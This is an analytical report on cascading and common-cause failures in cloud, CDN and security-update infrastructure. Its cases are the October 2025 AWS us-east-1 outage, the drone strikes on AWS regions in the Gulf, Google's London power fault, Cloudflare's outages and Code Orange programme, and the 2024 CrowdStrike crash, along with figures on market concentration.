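Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and restored the records by 02:25 Pacific time. Customers could reconnect by 02:40, as stored copies of the bad answer expired. The whole event lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes, and about four-fifths of it came after DynamoDB had recovered. The main disruptions in the region were as follows, in Pacific time:

| Service | Began | Ended | Duration |
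|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB (database) | 19 Oct, 23:48 | 20 Oct, 02:40 | 2 h 52 min |
| EC2 (starting virtual machines) | 19 Oct, 23:48 | 20 Oct, 13:50 | 14 h 2 min |
| Network Load Balancer (spreading traffic) | 20 Oct, 05:30 | 20 Oct, 14:09 | 8 h 39 min |
| Lambda (running short programs on demand) | 19 Oct, 23:51 | 20 Oct, 14:15 | 14 h 24 min |
| Redshift (data analysis, slowest clusters) | 19 Oct, 23:47 | 21 Oct, 04:05 | 28 h 18 min |

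EC2 rents out virtual machines, which are programs that behave like separate computers on a shared physical server. A management program holds a short lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes through a check that relies on DynamoDB. During the DNS fault, the checks failed and the leases began to lapse. Virtual machines already running carried on normally, but EC2 could not start new ones on servers whose leases had lapsed.

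Once DynamoDB returned, the management program began renewing leases across the region. It had so many to renew that leases timed out again before it finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse, and its engineers had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 04:14 they started limiting new work and restarting selected machines that ran the program, which emptied the queues. By 05:28 every server had a lease.

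Many of the new virtual machines then had no network connection, because the system that distributes network settings had hours of changes to work through and did not catch up until 10:36. Meanwhile, the Network Load Balancer's health checks were testing machines whose settings had not arrived. The machines failed one check and passed the next, so the service kept removing and restoring them. The extra work slowed the checks, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took healthy capacity out of service. Connection errors eased after engineers switched the failover off at 09:36.

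The outage was a cascading failure that began with a common-cause failure in the DNS automation. AWS's planned changes mostly address the cascade. They would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, add tests of lease recovery, and slow incoming work when queues grow long. These changes should shorten recovery even if another fault stops DynamoDB.

### Why customers in other regions noticed

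The separation between regions mostly held. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use them throughout the outage, although changes to and from the Virginia region, us-east-1, arrived late. But some functions that customers use worldwide depend on us-east-1.

One of them is Identity and Access Management (IAM), which records who may do what in a customer's account. According to BTW Media, which cites AWS's guidance, AWS runs the control planes of several services from one region, often us-east-1, including those of IAM, account management, public DNS records in Route 53 and the content delivery network CloudFront. The data planes are more widely spread, so existing permissions and DNS records keep working if us-east-1 fails, but customers may be unable to change them. Creating a storage container in S3 also depends on us-east-1, wherever the customer is,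 because AWS checks there that the name is not already in use anywhere in the world.

Because of these arrangements, some customers could not log in to the management console in other regions during the October outage. A problem with Redshift, the data analysis service, was harder to predict. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region could not run queries with IAM user credentials, because Redshift looked up their user groups through an IAM interface in Virginia. AWS called this a defect in Redshift. A customer who chose the Frankfurt region could not tell from that choice that their queries depended on a system in Virginia.

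These functions are probably concentrated in Virginia because it was AWS's first region, so features that belong to an account rather than a particular location started there. When AWS opened more regions, keeping one master copy avoided conflicting edits. If two regions could both edit an administrator's permissions, engineers would need rules for reconciling the changes, and a mistake could let a dismissed employee back in. Such functions don't have to run from Virginia, though, and AWS runs at least two of its worldwide control planes from Oregon.

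InfoQ (2025) reported that after AWS published its account, engineers debated redundancy, the use of several regions and leaving the public cloud. theCUBE Research, a technology analyst firm, argued that zones protect against physical failures but not against faults in shared control software, and recommended planning around separate regions and, where justified, separate clouds. A second region would have kept many applications running that night if their owners had set it up beforehand and could switch traffic to it without changing anything through Virginia. The owners would also have had to pay for spare servers and keep two copies of their data synchronised.

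### Earlier failures in Virginia

AWS publishes summaries of its most serious failures, and 11 of the 18 listed since 2011 have US East or Northern Virginia in their titles. The region is old and heavily used, so a fault there is more likely to be serious enough for the list. Five of the 11 date from 2011 to 2015, two from 2016 to 2020 and four from 2021 to 2025, so the list provides no evidence that large failures there are becoming more frequent. It does not include smaller failures.

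An earlier DynamoDB failure, on 20 September 2015, also affected services in the region that relied on the database, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* (2015). The dependence was therefore at least ten years old by October 2025.

The outage of 7 December 2021 had a different trigger but exposed similar dependencies between systems. An automated step to add capacity caused a surge of connections that overloaded the equipment between AWS's internal network and its main one. Customers could not change their Route 53 records, although existing records still worked. For nearly seven hours they could not open support cases, because the support system relied on the internal network. AWS promised a new support system that would run across several regions.

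In October 2025 the Support Center failed over to another region, as its designers intended, but customers could not use it for nearly three hours because a subsystem that holds account data was returning invalid data that blocked legitimate users. Engineers had prepared for the subsystem to stop responding but not for it to return invalid data, and Ariane 5's main computer had the same gap.

AWS has also reduced some of its other dependencies on Virginia. Its Security Token Service, which issues temporary login credentials, now handles requests to its worldwide address in the region where they originate. But requests to that address from regions that customers must switch on themselves still go to Virginia.

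The record shows an old weakness that AWS has repaired in places. It does not establish that the weakness has grown, because there are no published counts of the services that relied on us-east-1 in 2015 or 2021 to compare with 2025. The number may have grown because AWS has added services, though this is a guess.

### Drone strikes on two neighbouring regions

Both the DNS fault and the 2021 surge were software failures, which zones were not built to stop. The threat to zones was physical in March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three AWS facilities, two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel. Kahn (2026) reported outages in banking and payments.

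AWS had three zones each in the UAE and Bahrain. The drone strikes at first seriously impaired two zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The third UAE zone kept running, but according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*, some services there suffered because they depended on the damaged zones. TahawulTech reported that customers could not start new virtual machines anywhere in the region. Customers who had planned to rebuild in the surviving zone had to use another region.

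Some companies moved their services to Bahrain, where further disruption followed. On 2 March the software company Kong was moving its Middle East service to Bahrain's two healthy zones, according to its incident log, *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) reported a second disruption there later that month. According to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), Bahrain lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. The database company MongoDB told customers that they could not change or move their Bahrain workloads, or restore them from backup.

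AWS ultimately lost one zone in the UAE and the entire Bahrain region. On 15 September it announced that it could not restore data held only in those places. Recovery work continued on the other two UAE zones. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

Losing two of three zones can stop a whole region because many distributed databases keep three copies of their data, one in each zone, and accept a change only when a majority, called a quorum, confirms it. If one copy is lost, the other two still form a majority. If two are lost, the remaining copy cannot distinguish failed copies from unreachable ones that are accepting different changes, so it stops accepting changes itself. Three zones therefore protect such a system against the loss of one, and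 AWS acknowledged that the damage in Bahrain was more than its design could withstand.

The zones had separate buildings and power supplies, but an attacker can choose targets, and 100 kilometres is a short distance for a drone. The two regions were also exposed to the same war. This was a common-cause failure on a scale the designers had not planned for, but it was not drift. Nothing in the record suggests that the sites became less separate after AWS opened the Bahrain region in 2019 and the UAE region in 2022. The threat changed, which fits Alderson and Doyle's point that a system is robust only to a stated set of disturbances.

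### A power fault in London

Google's London region has three zones, a, b and c. At 06:53 on 20 October 2026, an underground cable failed outside a data centre that hosts zone b. The building had two mains feeds, a standby connection, batteries and generators, but it lost power seven minutes later. Google Cloud's final report (2026) explains how this happened.

A generator test on 14 October had revealed problems that needed repair, so engineers had opened the circuit breaker on the second feed. The building was running on the first feed alone when that feed failed. The batteries could carry it for about five minutes, which should have been long enough for the generators to start. Two controllers, one active and one on standby, were responsible for starting them. Both ran identical logic and used the same sensors, which sat on the grid side of the open breaker. The sensors detected live voltage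 on the second feed, although none of it could reach the building, so the controllers did not start the generators. The same reading caused the system to block staff when they tried to transfer the load remotely. Like Ariane 5's two guidance units, the two controllers protected only against one of them breaking.

Staff restored power to the data halls at 08:20, but many storage devices had shut down abruptly and needed hours to recover. Engineers held back other services to avoid making the problem worse. By 13:08, 6 hours and 8 minutes after the loss of power, 99.5 per cent of virtual machines were working. Euronews reported that the outage disrupted UK banks (*Power outage hits Google Cloud services disrupting UK banks*, 2026).

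Many customers had their virtual machines, disks or databases only in zone b, so their outage was the expected result of a zone failure. Google's terms for such products make customers responsible for recovery elsewhere.

Customers who used services spread across zones were also affected, and Google attributed this to two causes. Work redirected from zone b filled the spare capacity in zones a and c, and control-plane programs in the region were still calling components in the dead zone. The details varied by product:

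- Regional Persistent Disk keeps a copy of each disk in a second zone. Equipment in zone b failed in an unusual order, and Google is now looking for extra signals that would let the product recognise such a case. Databases that relied on these disks were slow to switch zones. Some customers of AlloyDB, a database service, waited up to 95 minutes for a failover to start.
- Apigee X, which manages traffic between companies' software, keeps three copies of its data and needs two to agree. A scheduling error had put two copies in zone b for some customers, so the service lost its quorum and returned errors for more than seven hours.
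- BigQuery, a data analysis service, relied on automatic scaling to add machines during the failover, and the scaling failed.
- Bigtable, a database, worked as intended. Customers who had paid for copies in several zones moved to the healthy ones automatically, where there was enough capacity.

Customers and Google therefore shared responsibility for the dependence. Customers chose to put some workloads in a single zone, but Google had left the hidden links in services it sold as able to survive the loss of a zone. Some customers had arranged their own failover but could not complete it because there was too little capacity or because the underlying storage was hard to copy. This was partly beyond their control, as customers cannot see how full a provider's other zones are. Growing demand for AI may make spare capacity even scarcer. Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company, told Haranas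 in September 2026 that people do not realise how scarce computing capacity is.

Google reconfigured the controllers to check the breaker's position as well as the voltage. It also began checking similar sites worldwide and froze planned maintenance there. It audited Apigee X, moved copies that were unevenly spread, and said it would enforce a rule that the three copies always run in three zones.

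London is a small example of a safety margin being removed on a known date. On 14 October the building went from two power feeds to one for a sensible reason, but the people who made that decision were counting on generators that would not start. The building had only one feed for six days, and Google does not say how long the controllers had been misconfigured. The Apigee copies may have gradually moved together, and Google has added an alarm for that, but it gives no dates for any such movement. Neither case establishes a long-term decline.

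In July 2022, several redundant cooling systems failed at once in a data centre hosting another London zone, according to Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022). In April 2023, a water leak in the Paris region made some pages of Google's management console fail worldwide because the console depended on requests to every region's control plane (Google Cloud, 2023). In 2026, Google found no effects outside London, which could mean that it had improved the separation between regions or only that this fault did not involve the same dependency.

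### How concentrated the cloud market is

Market shares are one of the few measures of the cloud industry available for several dates. Synergy Research Group estimated Amazon's share of spending on cloud infrastructure at about 34 per cent in mid-2018, Microsoft's at 14 and Google's at 6. Its estimates for the third quarter of 2025 were 29, 20 and 13 per cent. The three companies' combined share rose from about 54 to 62 per cent, but they contributed about 1,400 to the HHI both times because Amazon's share fell while the other two grew. Smaller providers add little to the index, so the market remains below the American threshold of 1,800 for high concentration.

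By this measure, the market has barely drifted towards a single provider. But more business is now exposed to one provider's failure because the market has grown. AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Haranas, up from about $6.1 billion in the same quarter of 2018. The index also treats each provider as a single unit, so it does not measure concentration within a region such as us-east-1, and Amazon does not publish how much of its cloud business runs there.

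## Cloudflare: one network in front of many websites

A content delivery network (CDN) is a network of data centres that receives visitors' requests on a website's behalf. It sits in front of the machines that run the site, whether those are in a cloud region or elsewhere. Cloudflare, which has data centres in hundreds of cities, is by far the most widely used CDN. It serves about a quarter of all websites, according to W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market share of Cloudflare*, a survey of ten million sites. In late 2025 Cloudflare failed twice in less than three weeks, and each time many otherwise unrelated sites stopped working at the same time.

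### What the network does and why sites join

A site joins by pointing its DNS name at the CDN's addresses. A visitor's request goes to a nearby data centre, where proxy software checks it against the owner's security rules. The data centre returns its copy of the page if it has one, and otherwise fetches the page from the site's own server, known as the origin. Copies in many cities make the site faster and provide redundancy, since another data centre can answer if one loses power.

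The other attraction is protection from floods like the one that hit Dyn. A network can absorb such a flood only if it has more capacity than the attackers can fill, and the largest floods grew significantly during 2025, according to Cloudflare (2025). Few sites could afford that capacity alone. A large network can spread the cost over its customers, because attackers rarely hit many of them at once. Each new customer then helps to pay for the next expansion, which favours networks that are already large. Cloudflare also has a free plan for small sites. It competes on speed too, and by its own measurements it was the fastest provider in 74 per cent of the 1,000 largest networks (Cloudflare, *2026 Birthday week*, 2026).

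Automated traffic now pushes even small sites behind a CDN. Mark Datysgeld, who leads the reference site ICANNWiki, writes in CircleID's *The Web Has Become a Content Delivery Network* (August 2026) that the site moved to Cloudflare because bots had crawled it relentlessly for two years, and that speed had little to do with it. He also cites the Wikimedia Foundation, which attributed a 50 per cent rise in its multimedia bandwidth largely to scraping for AI development. About 70 per cent of the 10,000 most popular mobile sites used a CDN in 2025, compared with 35 per cent of the top ten million.

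### A measured rise in concentration

The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, tracks how concentrated this market is. By its figures, the HHI for the 10,000 most visited websites rose from 2,448 in June 2021 to 3,410 in late 2025 (Phokeer, 2025, *How Consolidation is Eroding Internet Resilience*). Two randomly chosen CDN customers in this group therefore had about a 34 per cent chance of sharing a provider, up from 24 per cent.

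Internet Society's *About the Market Concentration Data* explains the method. W3Techs downloads pages from the sites in its sample and identifies the companies behind them from technical clues such as DNS records. The Internet Society turns the counts into market shares and calculates the index from those. Ford and Gahnberg (2022), in *CDN market concentration*, reported values for three sample sizes in March 2022, which allows a comparison with the latest ones:

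| Sites surveyed | HHI, March 2022 | Latest HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 2,588 | 3,653 (2026) |
| Top 10,000 | 3,109 | 3,410 (late 2025) |
| About 10 million | 6,375 | 6,701 (2026) |

The 2026 values come from the Internet Society's *Market Concentration* page. The Internet Society (2026) removed the top 10,000 from that page in a February redesign but still supplies the data to researchers.

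One organisation measured all three samples at different dates and found a rise in each, which is good evidence of drift in the market as a whole. In the top 10,000, more than two-thirds of the increase came in the first nine months. The Internet Society classes a market as highly concentrated above 2,500, and this sample crossed that threshold during the period. American regulators now use a threshold of 1,800, and by that standard the market was already highly concentrated in 2021.

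The index is based on each provider's share of the sites that use a CDN, so it leaves out sites without one. Those sites are a shrinking part of the web. W3Techs found no CDN on 94.5 per cent of all sites in January 2016, according to its *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of reverse proxy services* (2025), and on 73.4 per cent in April 2026. More of the web is therefore exposed to CDN failures than the index alone suggests.

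The index also doesn't weight sites by traffic or revenue. Streaming Media Blog's *An Update on the Latest CDN Industry Trends, Challenges and Market Sizing* (2026) estimated 2025 revenue from delivering content at $1.5 billion for Amazon's CloudFront, $1.25 billion for Akamai and only $500 million for Cloudflare. The article's estimates for the whole market give an HHI of roughly 1,700, half the Internet Society's figure. Much of that revenue comes from video and large downloads, and Cloudflare carries little of either. It dominates the market for ordinary web pages, where many customers are on free or cheap plans.

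Sites that use two CDNs also make market share harder to measure. W3Techs' *Usage of reverse proxy services broken down by ranking* (2025) put Cloudflare's share at 64 per cent of the top 10,000 sites with a known provider. The square of that share alone would exceed the Internet Society's entire index for the same group. The most likely explanation is that W3Techs counts a site with two providers under both, and the Internet Society then scales the shares down to add up to 100. The direction of the trend is more reliable than any single value.

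Cloudflare's share of all websites kept growing after the two outages. It was 19.4 per cent in January 2022 and 19.2 per cent three years later. It then rose from 20.0 per cent at the start of November 2025 to 22.0 per cent in April 2026, according to W3Techs (2026), and to 23.9 per cent by mid-July, according to W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026). That is about as much growth in eight and a half months as in all of 2021. Website owners who face bots every day evidently accepted an outage of a few hours in exchange for protection.

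### 18 November 2025: a file that grew too long

Cloudflare's Bot Management product uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from an automated program. The model reads a file listing its features, the individual traits of a request that it takes into account. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every few minutes and sent it to every machine on its network, because attackers change tactics quickly. Cloudflare's account of the outage (2025) sets out how the file stopped the network:

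1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database that supplied the file. They wanted each user's queries to run under that user's own account, so that one bad query could not affect others. The change also made a second, underlying set of tables visible.
2. The query that built the file asked for the columns of a table without specifying which database to look in. It now returned duplicates from the second set.
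3. The duplicates took the file past 200 features. The proxy software reserved memory for no more than 200, which had seemed ample because the model used about 60.
4. The newer version of the proxy had no way to handle a file over the limit. It crashed, and visitors received an error page.

Visitors began seeing errors shortly before 11:30. ThousandEyes, which monitors networks from outside, found that many services relying on Cloudflare failed within minutes. Visitors could still connect but received server errors, so the network was still carrying requests to machines that could not process them.

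Engineers were changing the permissions on one part of the database cluster at a time. The query ran every five minutes and produced a bad file only when it ran on a changed part. The whole network therefore kept failing and recovering, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, hosted elsewhere, happened to go down at the same time, which strengthened that suspicion. Engineers stopped the bad files at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

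Cloudflare's data centres can take over for one another when a cable breaks or a building loses power, but all of them received the same file. Engineers changed the database gradually, but this did not contain the failure because the distribution system sent the resulting file everywhere at once. The older version of the proxy, which some customers still used, did not crash. It gave every request a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots also blocked real visitors. As with Ariane 5, the spares received the same input as the main system, and that input exceeded a limit that engineers had considered generous.

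### 5 December 2025: a switch nobody had used that way

The second outage began with an urgent change to Cloudflare's firewall. Researchers had disclosed a serious vulnerability in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, and Cloudflare wanted the firewall to examine more of each request to catch attacks that exploited it. Cloudflare's report on the December outage (2025) describes two changes. The first enlarged the memory that held each request, and engineers released it gradually. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned the tool off with a second change, which they made through the global configuration system that reaches every server within seconds.

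To turn the tool off, engineers used a killswitch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty firewall rule. They had used it before, but never on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The older proxy skipped the rule correctly, then looked for its results, which did not exist, and returned an error. The bug had been in the code for years. The errors affected customers who used both the older proxy and Cloudflare's standard firewall rules, who accounted for about 28 per cent of the web traffic Cloudflare served. Engineers reversed the change, and service returned after 25 minutes.

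*Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) pointed out that a feature meant to make the service more reliable had contributed to the failure. The post still favours killswitches, since engineers need ways to change a system's behaviour in an emergency.

The newer proxy, written in a different programming language, handled the December change without error, but it was the one that crashed in November. Cloudflare was running two programs that did the same job, with each customer's traffic going through only one. Having both limited the number of sites that failed, but neither program could take over when the other failed.

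A single bad configuration could affect more sites than before, but neither report shows that Cloudflare's own safety margins had shrunk. The December bug was old, and the November limit was still more than three times normal use.

### Why customers could not simply leave

Switching away from a failed CDN means changing the site's DNS records to point to the origin or to another provider. In November most Cloudflare customers could not do this through its control panel because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test that tells people from bots, which failed when the proxy did. Only customers who were already logged in, or had set up access for their own software, could still make changes. Login failed for most others from 11:30 to 13:10, and was unreliable again from 14:40 to 15:30, when a backlog of attempts overloaded the system.

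DNS was not on Cloudflare's list of affected services. For customers who also used Cloudflare for DNS, the records kept working and sending visitors to the broken proxy. According to W3Techs' figures for September 2026, 98.2 per cent of sites that use Cloudflare for DNS and have a known proxy provider also use Cloudflare's proxy. Phokeer considers such bundles a weakness because a mistake in one service can spread to the others.

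An owner who did get in could remove the proxy, but doing so also removes the filter against traffic floods and bots, exposes the origin server's address to attackers, and may send the server more traffic than it can handle. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for companies to ask after the outage, including who had approved emergency DNS changes and whether staff had set up new services "just for now" that were still running.

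### Code Orange and the February fault

On 19 December 2025 Cloudflare announced a programme in *Code Orange* (2025), named after its term for work that takes priority over everything else. The company already released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, starting with free ones. It did not do this for configuration changes, which its Quicksilver system delivered to 90 per cent of servers within seconds. That speed is useful against attackers, but Cloudflare conceded that it is rarely necessary. It promised to finish the programme's main work by the end of March 2026.

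In February, part of this work caused another outage. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, and Cloudflare announces to other networks that traffic for those addresses should come to it. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that engineers were automating the removal of blocks that customers no longer wanted, which staff had done by hand. The new cleanup task was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it sent the filter's name without a value. The server treated this as a request for every block, and the task began deleting them all.

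An engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes. By then Cloudflare had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of those customers had brought, and traffic could no longer reach them. The task processed the blocks one at a time, so staff could intervene before it reached the rest. Tests had covered the steps a customer would take but not a program acting on its own. The last customers recovered at 23:03. According to the report's timeline, that was just over five hours after the deletions began, but its summary gives a total of six hours and seven minutes.

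Many customers could restore their blocks through the control panel, but Laravel, whose cloud service hosts other companies' applications, could not because its blocks were locked in a withdrawn state (Laravel, 2026). Its applications and databases ran normally, but nobody could reach them. Cloudflare was still building the system that would have let it quickly restore the earlier settings.

Cloudflare (2026) reported on 1 May that it had completed Code Orange in April, slightly late:

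| Promised in December 2025 | Reported in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gradual release of every configuration change | A new system, Snapstone, releases changes in stages and reverses them automatically if errors rise. Internal changes no longer go out instantly "in most cases". |
| Sensible behaviour when a component fails | Products keep the last working configuration. Without one, each either lets traffic through or blocks it, depending on which is safer. |
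| Emergency access that does not depend on the failed service | Eighteen key services have backup sign-in routes, and more than 200 staff practised using them on 7 April. |

Under the new rules, the proxies would have rejected November's oversized file and kept using the old one. Cloudflare has also begun splitting services into separate copies for different groups of customers. Its system for running customers' own programs already works this way, and updates reach free customers first. This reduces the risk of everyone failing together, but it exposes free customers to new faults first.

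To stop these practices from eroding, Cloudflare wrote its engineering rules into a mandatory "Codex" and uses AI to check all its code against them. If the AI finds that code breaks the rules, a person must review it. This guards directly against drift, but the AI reviewer is itself a shared component, so an error it overlooks could get through in any team's code.

Most of the evidence that Code Orange worked comes from Cloudflare itself. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists only one Cloudflare failure, the February fault, which is encouraging. But November's outage was the first since 2019 to stop most of the company's core traffic, so seven months without another would not have been unusual even if nothing had changed.

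### What a second network costs

Phokeer recommends that essential services use more than one CDN. Large video companies already do, but according to Streaming Media Blog, some that used four to six networks now use two or three because they saw no benefit from more. In the same period, Edgio went bankrupt, StackPath closed and Lumen left the CDN business. The video companies that cut back still have a backup, but they have less redundancy than before.

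For a big buyer, spare capacity is harder to get than a good price per gigabyte. In one recent tender worth tens of millions of dollars a year, five providers quoted prices within $0.0001 of one another for North America. But providers have stopped expanding without guaranteed revenue or traffic. As with cloud zones, a customer who wants the second network to carry everything in an emergency may have to pay for capacity that normally goes unused.

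Running two networks also takes staff time. Engineers must write each security rule twice and test both versions, or attackers will use the weaker network. Both networks must copy pages from the origin server, which increases its load. Some service must direct visitors to whichever network is working. If that is either provider's DNS service, the two networks still share a component.

Whether a second network is worthwhile depends on what an hour offline costs. Haranas cites an average of $1.85 million an hour for a serious business outage. At that rate, a company taken fully offline by both the November and December outages would have lost about $6.4 million, or a little over $1 million for each year since 2019. That could justify a second contract and the engineers to run it. A shop that loses $1,000 an hour would have lost less than $600 a year, and if it is on a free plan, adding a second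 network may mean paying for one for the first time. WMTips' *Content Delivery Networks* (2026) found that 85.9 per cent of sites with a CDN use only one.

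## Software updates: CrowdStrike in 2024 and the open-source package registries

Cloudflare could take many websites down at once because it ran the machines in front of them. Software suppliers can also crash many computers at once, even though they don't own them, by sending out a faulty update to code or settings. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out one faulty file, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and government offices.

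### How an update reaches the spares

An update channel is fast, reaches every machine and can change files that ordinary programs cannot. Security vendors need these properties because an attacker who finds one unprotected computer can often use it to get into the others, but the same properties also spread faulty updates.

Suppose a hospital keeps its patient records on one server and has a backup server in another building, with separate power and network connections. A fire or a broken disk will not stop both. But the hospital runs the same security software on both, since an unprotected backup would be an easy target, and both install the same updates within minutes of each other. If an update crashes the first server, it will almost certainly crash the second too.

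The CrowdStrike file reached computers that were online between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that were switched off or disconnected throughout those 78 minutes did not receive it. A standby server kept running and up to date so that it could take over in seconds was therefore exposed, unlike a spare machine left switched off.

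### The twenty-first input

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each computer to look for signs of attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A crash in the kernel stops the whole computer, while a crash in an ordinary program closes only that program. Falcon's kernel driver loads early in startup to catch malicious software that starts before ordinary programs do.

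CrowdStrike updates the sensor by releasing new versions of its code and, between versions, by sending "Rapid Response Content", files of patterns that the sensor matches against activity on the computer. The sensor's code defines templates, each with a fixed set of fields, and CrowdStrike's analysts fill in the fields to describe a new kind of attack.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to sensor version 7.11, released on 28 February 2024. This version added a template for detecting attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

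For nearly five months this did no harm. In March and April CrowdStrike released four sets of patterns that used the template. All of them had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches any value, so the sensor never had to check the value there. On 19 July the company released two more sets, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The sensor had a list of only 20 values, so it read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

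The file had to get past several checks on the way:

| Check | Why it missed the fault | What CrowdStrike changed |
|---|---|---|
| Building the sensor | No step compared the 21 fields defined with the 20 values supplied | The build tool has compared them since 27 July 2024 |
| Automated tests (12 fixed cases) | Every case had a wildcard in the 21st field | Tests now put a specific value in each field |
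| Stress test of the template, 5 March | The test patterns matched any value | Each new set of patterns gets its own test |
| Validation of the new file | The validator worked from the definition, which said 21 | An extra check, due by 19 August 2024 |
| The sensor on the customer's computer | It did not check the length of the list before reading | A length check, added on 25 July 2024 |

These checks were redundant, since any one of them could have stopped the file, but they were far from independent. Both sets of tests used a wildcard in the one field that mattered, and the validator relied on the same wrong definition as the patterns it was checking. A sixth check built on that definition would have helped very little, for the same reason that a third Ariane guidance unit would not have saved the rocket.

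CrowdStrike gave three reasons for releasing the July file with confidence: the March stress test, trust in the validator, and the success of the earlier releases. Those earlier releases resemble the uneventful small steps in Dekker's account of drift. None of them had tested the 21st field, so their success was no evidence about it. The record still doesn't establish drift, because the mismatch dates to a single release in February and CrowdStrike has published nothing that would show whether its testing had weakened over the years.

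### What a staged rollout would have caught

CrowdStrike already released new sensor versions through a staged rollout, in which a supplier sends a change to a few machines first and to the rest only if those keep working. New versions went to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

Content updates did not go through these stages. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, testified to a congressional subcommittee that the company sent them out 10 to 12 times a day and had treated them differently from code, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*. This was understandable, because the files held data rather than code, CrowdStrike had designed the sensor to cope with bad ones, and a pattern that arrives a day late may arrive after the attack. But choosing to run an older sensor protected customers from the faulty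 file only if the sensor predated version 7.11, because the file went to every version from 7.11 on. Some of those customers probably believed that their version setting covered every update.

CrowdStrike was sending out 11 updates a day, or about 4,000 a year. If only one in 10,000 crashed computers, a bad update would still go out about every two and a half years. No realistic amount of testing brings the rate to zero, so it matters how many machines receive a bad file before anyone notices. If CrowdStrike had first sent the July file to 1 per cent of the affected computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. The crash happened the next time Windows notified the sensor of the relevant activity, so a fairly short wait would probably have been enough to reveal the fault.

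A staged rollout is much less effective against a dormant fault. Version 7.11 went through all the normal stages, and the mismatch stayed hidden because nothing had triggered it. Microsoft's Exchange Online outage in November 2026 involved two bugs, one of which had gone unnoticed for three months. To catch faults like these, engineers have to trigger them in tests, as CrowdStrike now does by putting a specific value in each field.

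### Less than one per cent of Windows machines

In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft put the number of affected Windows computers at 8.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the total. It attributed the wide effects to CrowdStrike's use by large organisations that run critical services. A count of machines or a national market share would have given little warning of this, because CrowdStrike could have a small share of all computers and still protect the check-in desks, the dispatch system and the laboratory in one city.

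Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some factories and ports closed for a time. The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) reports that public safety systems were also affected. The effects on hospitals are the best measured, because researchers in San Diego were already scanning hospital networks for a project to detect ransomware. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals for which data were available, or 34 per cent. It identified 1,098 services that had stopped responding, 239 of which were directly related to patient care, including access to health records and scans and some fetal monitoring systems.

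The scans detect whether a hospital's systems could be reached from the internet, not whether doctors could still use them inside the building. Some of the 759 hospitals would have had trouble on an ordinary day. One of the two scanning methods gives a rough idea of how many, since it recorded about six failures a day in the two weeks before the outage and 128 on the day itself.

### Repair by hand

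CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that did not fix computers that had already crashed. Many restarted, loaded the driver early in startup, read the bad file and crashed again. They could not stay on long enough for an administrator to fix them over the network. Tully and colleagues write that repair required someone with direct access to each machine.

An early note from the Congressional Research Service (2024) gives a different account, in which most customers could restart and receive the corrected file automatically. Neither source gives a count. Some computers presumably downloaded the new file before crashing again. Even if only half of the 8.5 million computers needed a visit, at 15 minutes each, the visits would have taken about a million hours.

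Encryption made recovery harder because many companies protect their hard drives with BitLocker, a Windows feature, and technicians needed a recovery key for each drive before they could delete the faulty file. According to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*, the outage itself prevented some organisations from getting their keys. Cloudflare's locked-out customers were in a similar position in November 2025.

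Recovery times varied widely. Tully and colleagues used address scans to time how long hospital services were down and found that 58 per cent were back within six hours, while 8 per cent took more than 48 hours. By 29 July, the number of Falcon's Windows sensors online was about 99 per cent of the number in the week before the update, which is within the normal weekly variation.

### Where the repairs stand in late 2026

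CrowdStrike now releases content in stages to successively larger groups of computers, pausing after each to collect data. Its *One Year Later* (2025) describes two further changes. Customers can set different schedules for test machines and critical ones, or hold a system at a particular content version. The sensor can also detect that a computer is crashing repeatedly and switch it to safe mode, which should spare staff many visits to crashed machines. These descriptions come from the company itself, but the changes address the failures that its analysis identified.

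Since 2025, Microsoft has also required other security companies in its partner programme to release updates group by group and watch for problems, SecurityWeek reported that June.

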